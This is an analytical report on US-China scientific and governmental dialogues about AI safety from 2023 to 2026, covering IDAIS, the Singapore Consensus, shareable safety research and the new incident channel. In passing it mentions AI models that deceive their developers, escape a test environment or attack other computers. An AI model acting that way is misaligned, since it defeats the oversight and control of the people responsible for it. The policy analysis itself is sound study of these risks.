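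Comparing terms during the two days in Dubai addressed a real difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of a model that deceives its developers, while a Chinese official may hear a proposal about hacking, censorship or national security. The two institutions have therefore produced a glossary of AI terms, much as American and Chinese nuclear scientists did in 2008. A glossary can stop negotiators from spending a year on a text that each side understands differently, though it cannot make either government want to reach an agreement.

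As a former official, Kahl knows how the Pentagon makes decisions, but he served under Joe Biden, so his closest contacts have probably left government too. This is less of a problem for the Chinese participants, because the party in power in China does not change.

Other unofficial talks cover AI along with other subjects. The National Committee on US-China Relations (2025), an American nonprofit, published the conclusions of an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy, in which participants discussed semiconductors and AI and proposed more communication between the governments. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes an August meeting in Beijing where Chinese officials met with think tanks and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit. Talks that mix officials and outsiders are usually called "Track 1.5".

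### Concordia AI and the Singapore Consensus

Concordia AI, a small organisation in Beijing, works as a go-between for the two research communities. It explains Chinese work on AI safety to English-speaking readers and brings foreign scientists to safety sessions at Chinese conferences. Siddiqui and colleagues took many of the Chinese government documents for their study from Concordia's 2023 report *State of AI Safety in China*.

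Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, was previously affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. In 2020 he co-authored a long report with Bengio, several OpenAI staff and many others on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. Kwan Yee Ng, also of Concordia, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs. According to Bucknall and colleagues, 30 countries backed the interim edition, including the United States and China. In both cases, the same few people went on to work together again.

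The meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025 is the clearest example of a conference giving rise to a dialogue. ICLR was taking place in the city that week, so more than 100 researchers could stay an extra day without a second journey or visa. They came from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Singapore's government supported the event. The meeting's planning committee included Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who has advised the Chinese government. All four had taken part in IDAIS.

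The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sorts open problems into three groups: assessing how dangerous a system is, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them after release. It also identifies research that rivals might share out of self-interest, because an accident with one developer's model could hurt the others.

More company researchers attended than at most Track II meetings, which is valuable given how much their employers now keep secret. But a list of research priorities commits nobody to do the research, and this one was relatively easy to agree on because a scientist who thinks a topic unimportant can leave it to others. Some of the same people organised IDAIS and the Singapore meeting, so several seemingly independent channels are to a large extent one network of perhaps a dozen well-connected people. That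 network would suffer badly if a few of them retired or lost the confidence of their governments.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Researchers who want their governments to cooperate have to answer the objection that joint safety work would help the other side. Bucknall and colleagues tried to answer it by asking four questions about each area of research. Would cooperation advance the world's most powerful AI capabilities? Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead? Would it reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a power grid? And would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by tampering with shared software?

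They applied these questions to four areas and judged verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure or evaluations. The table compares an example from verification (checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model) with one from evaluations (testing whether a model has dangerous abilities).

| Risk | Checking computing power | Testing for dangerous abilities |
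|---|---|---|
| Advancing capabilities generally | Low, because measuring a training run does not improve the model | Mostly indirect, as developers may compete for high scores |
| Helping the rival's capabilities | Low if both sides check only agreed facts | Higher, because ways to draw out a model's best performance also improve it |
| Revealing other secrets | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Tests of cyberattacks or weapons may involve classified knowledge |
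| Giving an opening for harm | A rival could hide a flaw in the checking tool and cheat | Joint tests may need special access to models and systems |

The second row explains much of the difference. To find out the most a model can do, testers look for the instructions that produce the best results. Researchers discovered, for example, that models solved many more problems when told to think step by step, and developers soon built this technique into their products. A Chinese tester who showed an American laboratory such a technique would also be showing it how to improve its models. By contrast, two states can agree beforehand on what an inspector may measure. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others photograph them from the air with certified cameras of a set resolution.

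Verification also carries risks, because if two rivals write a checking tool together, one of them could leave a hidden flaw that lets it pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws. That would help with software, though flaws in chips are harder to find this way.

The areas are also less distinct than they sound. Some evaluations, such as tests of whether a model makes up facts, would reveal few secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise governments to avoid evaluations altogether. They based their ratings on reasoning about examples, without measuring how much information leaked in past projects, and they left the benefits for later research. This is a large gap, because the safest work to share may be the least useful. Protocols, for example, score well partly because they contain what both sides already know.

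Siddiqui and colleagues instead looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents from the two countries, about twice as many Chinese as American, which they read in the original languages. They marked each passage that described a risk or a way of governing AI, then graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. Two researchers graded each topic separately and talked through their disagreements.

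The overlap was at least moderate for every major type of risk except privacy. For example, it was strong for transparency towards users. An American framework treats information about a system and its outputs as the basis of accountability, and a Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose similar information about their models. The study also found agreement that AI should be reliable and that many groups should have a say in governing it.

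Some of this agreement means little, since any government would say it wants AI to be reliable. Similar wording may also hide differences in purpose, as with *anquan*. Many of the American passages came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that some American interests, such as influencing technical standards, last from one president to the next. The list of topics is still a reasonable starting point for an agenda, but it reflects the two governments' positions in spring 2024.

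Saad Siddiqui, who helped lead both studies, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. So people who organise dialogues produced some of the main research on what dialogues could achieve. This is no reason to reject the studies' arguments, which readers can check for themselves.

### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023. That month the United States and China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at a British summit recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

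When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In principle, Track II talks should prevent such misunderstandings, because participants can find out beforehand what the other side wants to discuss. But the Chinese government may have understood the American agenda and preferred its own. The governments later agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but Biden left office before it took place.

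His government got one result. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as an agreement that also keeps AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the published sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. A country could use AI to detect incoming missiles and recommend a response, and still comply as long as a person gave the order. The statement also provides no way to check compliance.

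In its 2022 nuclear strategy, the United States had already committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so no scientist had to persuade Washington in 2024. It is less clear why China agreed to affirm the same principle jointly. The Brookings and Tsinghua group, which included well-connected Chinese participants, had discussed AI and international security for five years by then and may have made the idea familiar in Beijing. But Xi gave up very little by endorsing it, since there is no sign that he wanted a machine to decide for him.

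### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The next week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports.

The talks began four months later as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They mainly discussed a tariff truce that was about to expire and Chinese supplies of rare-earth magnets, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that they also discussed a way to communicate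 about AI. China's Ministry of Commerce later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the list of results the White House published afterwards. The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

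The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, and the new usage blurs that useful distinction. It was the first term the presidents reportedly agreed on, after Track II participants had spent years comparing definitions. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) shows that the Chinese foreign ministry was still using "AI" three days after the summit.

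In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues considered testing one of the harder areas to share. Exchanging general procedures would avoid most of the danger, but exchanging the tests themselves, or ways of getting the most out of a model, would not.

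The incident channel still lacks its most important parts. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Researchers could help fill these gaps. Bucknall and colleagues had proposed that rivals work on a common definition of an AI incident and on rules for who should be told what. Without such a definition and rules, an American official who receives a call about a Chinese model that has escaped its test environment will have to guess whether the caller is asking for help or making an excuse.

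Trump and Xi met for a third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that "no major military operation" should start without one, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement but is much less firm, because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Without a written text, it is hard to know what a Chinese general would think the commitment forbids. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), has Xi saying more generally that AI must always remain under human control.

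It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were again preparing for it through the trade consultations. In an opinion article for Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as upcoming and suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December neither government seems to have announced that it had taken place, and no list of participants appears to be public. He Lifeng and Bessent, neither of whom has a background in machine learning, led the September session, so they or their staff would be the obvious attendees.

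### What moved the leaders

The first reason to think scientists contributed is that their discussions came before similar statements by governments. In Venice in September 2024, IDAIS participants called for agreements on reporting incidents, two years before the governments announced an incident channel. In 2025 they wanted proof of safety before deployment, and in 2026 Bessent spoke of testing before release. The Track II group in Dubai discussed loss of control a year before Xi spoke in Shenzhen of keeping AI under human control.

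The evidence about who might have carried these ideas to officials is much weaker. Yao and Xue have unusual standing in China. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024, and a month later the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution that called for a system to oversee the safety of AI. But the letter praised Yao's teaching and research and did not concern the risks he had discussed with Bengio. In the United States, the National Committee that hosted Bessent's speech had also run the digital economy dialogue whose participants wanted more official contact. The speech shows that the organisation can get a cabinet member to speak at its event, but it does not show that he read its recommendations.

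Tsinghua's own report opens with the May summit and then turns to the dialogue with Brookings, an order that suggests a connection. Stronger evidence of one would be a document like Millionshchikov's 1972 memorandum, or a negotiator's recollection of hearing about the incident channel from a particular scientist. Such records may exist in both capitals without being public.

Each of the official results has a simpler explanation. Governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and people immediately compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, so diplomats could have thought of it without reading the Venice statement. Both governments also had recent reasons to worry. By April 2026, Anthropic was already withholding its Mythos model. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) attributes the May agreement to a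 shared fear that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and the governments settled on a channel for incidents in September.

Bargaining could explain the timing too. The AI talks took place between officials whose main job was to preserve a trade truce. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks alongside a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the truce to January 2027. An AI dialogue requires little of either government, and both leaders can present it as a success. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that American officials announced plans for the incident line before the two presidents had met in Washington.

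Cooperation went further under Trump than under Biden, which suggests that scientists' advice was not the main cause, though the comparison is rough. Biden's officials wanted to talk about extreme risks and brought experts to Geneva to do it, but their dialogue met only once. Trump's administration avoided the word "safety", as Siddiqui and colleagues note, and in Shenzhen Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Yet his government agreed to a new dialogue and an incident channel within nine months of 2026.

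This counts against the idea that scientists persuaded Washington, but they may have persuaded Beijing, which had been the more reluctant side in Geneva. Evangelista's account of how closed states take advice even gives reason to expect this. But China's leaders had other reasons for growing more interested between 2024 and 2026. Their own companies' models had become far more capable, and American companies had begun to withhold models that might threaten Chinese computers.

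Leaders may also listen to outsiders who are not researchers. Henry Kissinger was one of the few private citizens known to have discussed AI risks with Xi in person, which he did in 2023. He had no training in computer science, but he had dealt with China's leaders for fifty years and could rely on others for the technical argument, as he had once relied on Doty's group.

Most plausibly, scientists made certain ideas available and leaders took up the few that suited them. An incident hotline suited both governments, but the Beijing red lines, which would oblige companies to stop building certain systems, have no counterpart in the results the White House published. Scientists' influence would be clearer if the governments adopted a specific, inconvenient measure that only scientists had been asking for.

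### Contact during the political freeze

Defenders of these ties also argue, more modestly, that they are worth maintaining even when governments are not using them. This argument does not depend on scientists having caused anything. Official talks on AI stopped after Geneva and did not resume for more than two years. Meanwhile, researchers met in Venice, Singapore, Shanghai and Dubai, the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue continued, and academics in the two countries kept writing papers together. When the governments wanted to talk again, they could draw on people who already knew each other and had spent years working on a shared vocabulary.

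Researchers' dialogues can inform talks between governments only if officials consult the people who took part. Trade officials ran the 2026 talks, and it is unclear whether they asked anyone from IDAIS or the Dubai meetings for advice. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026), a podcast episode made days after the Beijing summit, asked what role Track II exchanges could still play, which suggests that the organisers considered the question open.

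The freeze was also less complete than the argument implies. Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement in the middle of it, and Bessent and He were in regular contact about tariffs throughout 2025. The two governments always had a way to reach each other, but they did not want to discuss AI, and unofficial meetings could not make them want to.

The survival of the dialogues also does not show that research cooperation as a whole survived. A meeting of 30 people needs a grant, a hotel and a country that will give everyone a visa. It can continue while thousands of ordinary collaborations end, as some have under the new funding rules. The data on safety papers that Bucknall and colleagues used exclude 2023 and 2024, which were incomplete, so they do not cover the years in question. Dialogues that lapsed or never found funding are also easy to overlook.

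The dialogues may also have survived partly because they pose little threat to either government. Neither has much reason to stop a professor from signing a non-binding statement. Beijing has been much stricter with company staff, yet the new incident channel will need someone who knows how a Chinese laboratory would respond if one of its models attacked somebody else's computers.
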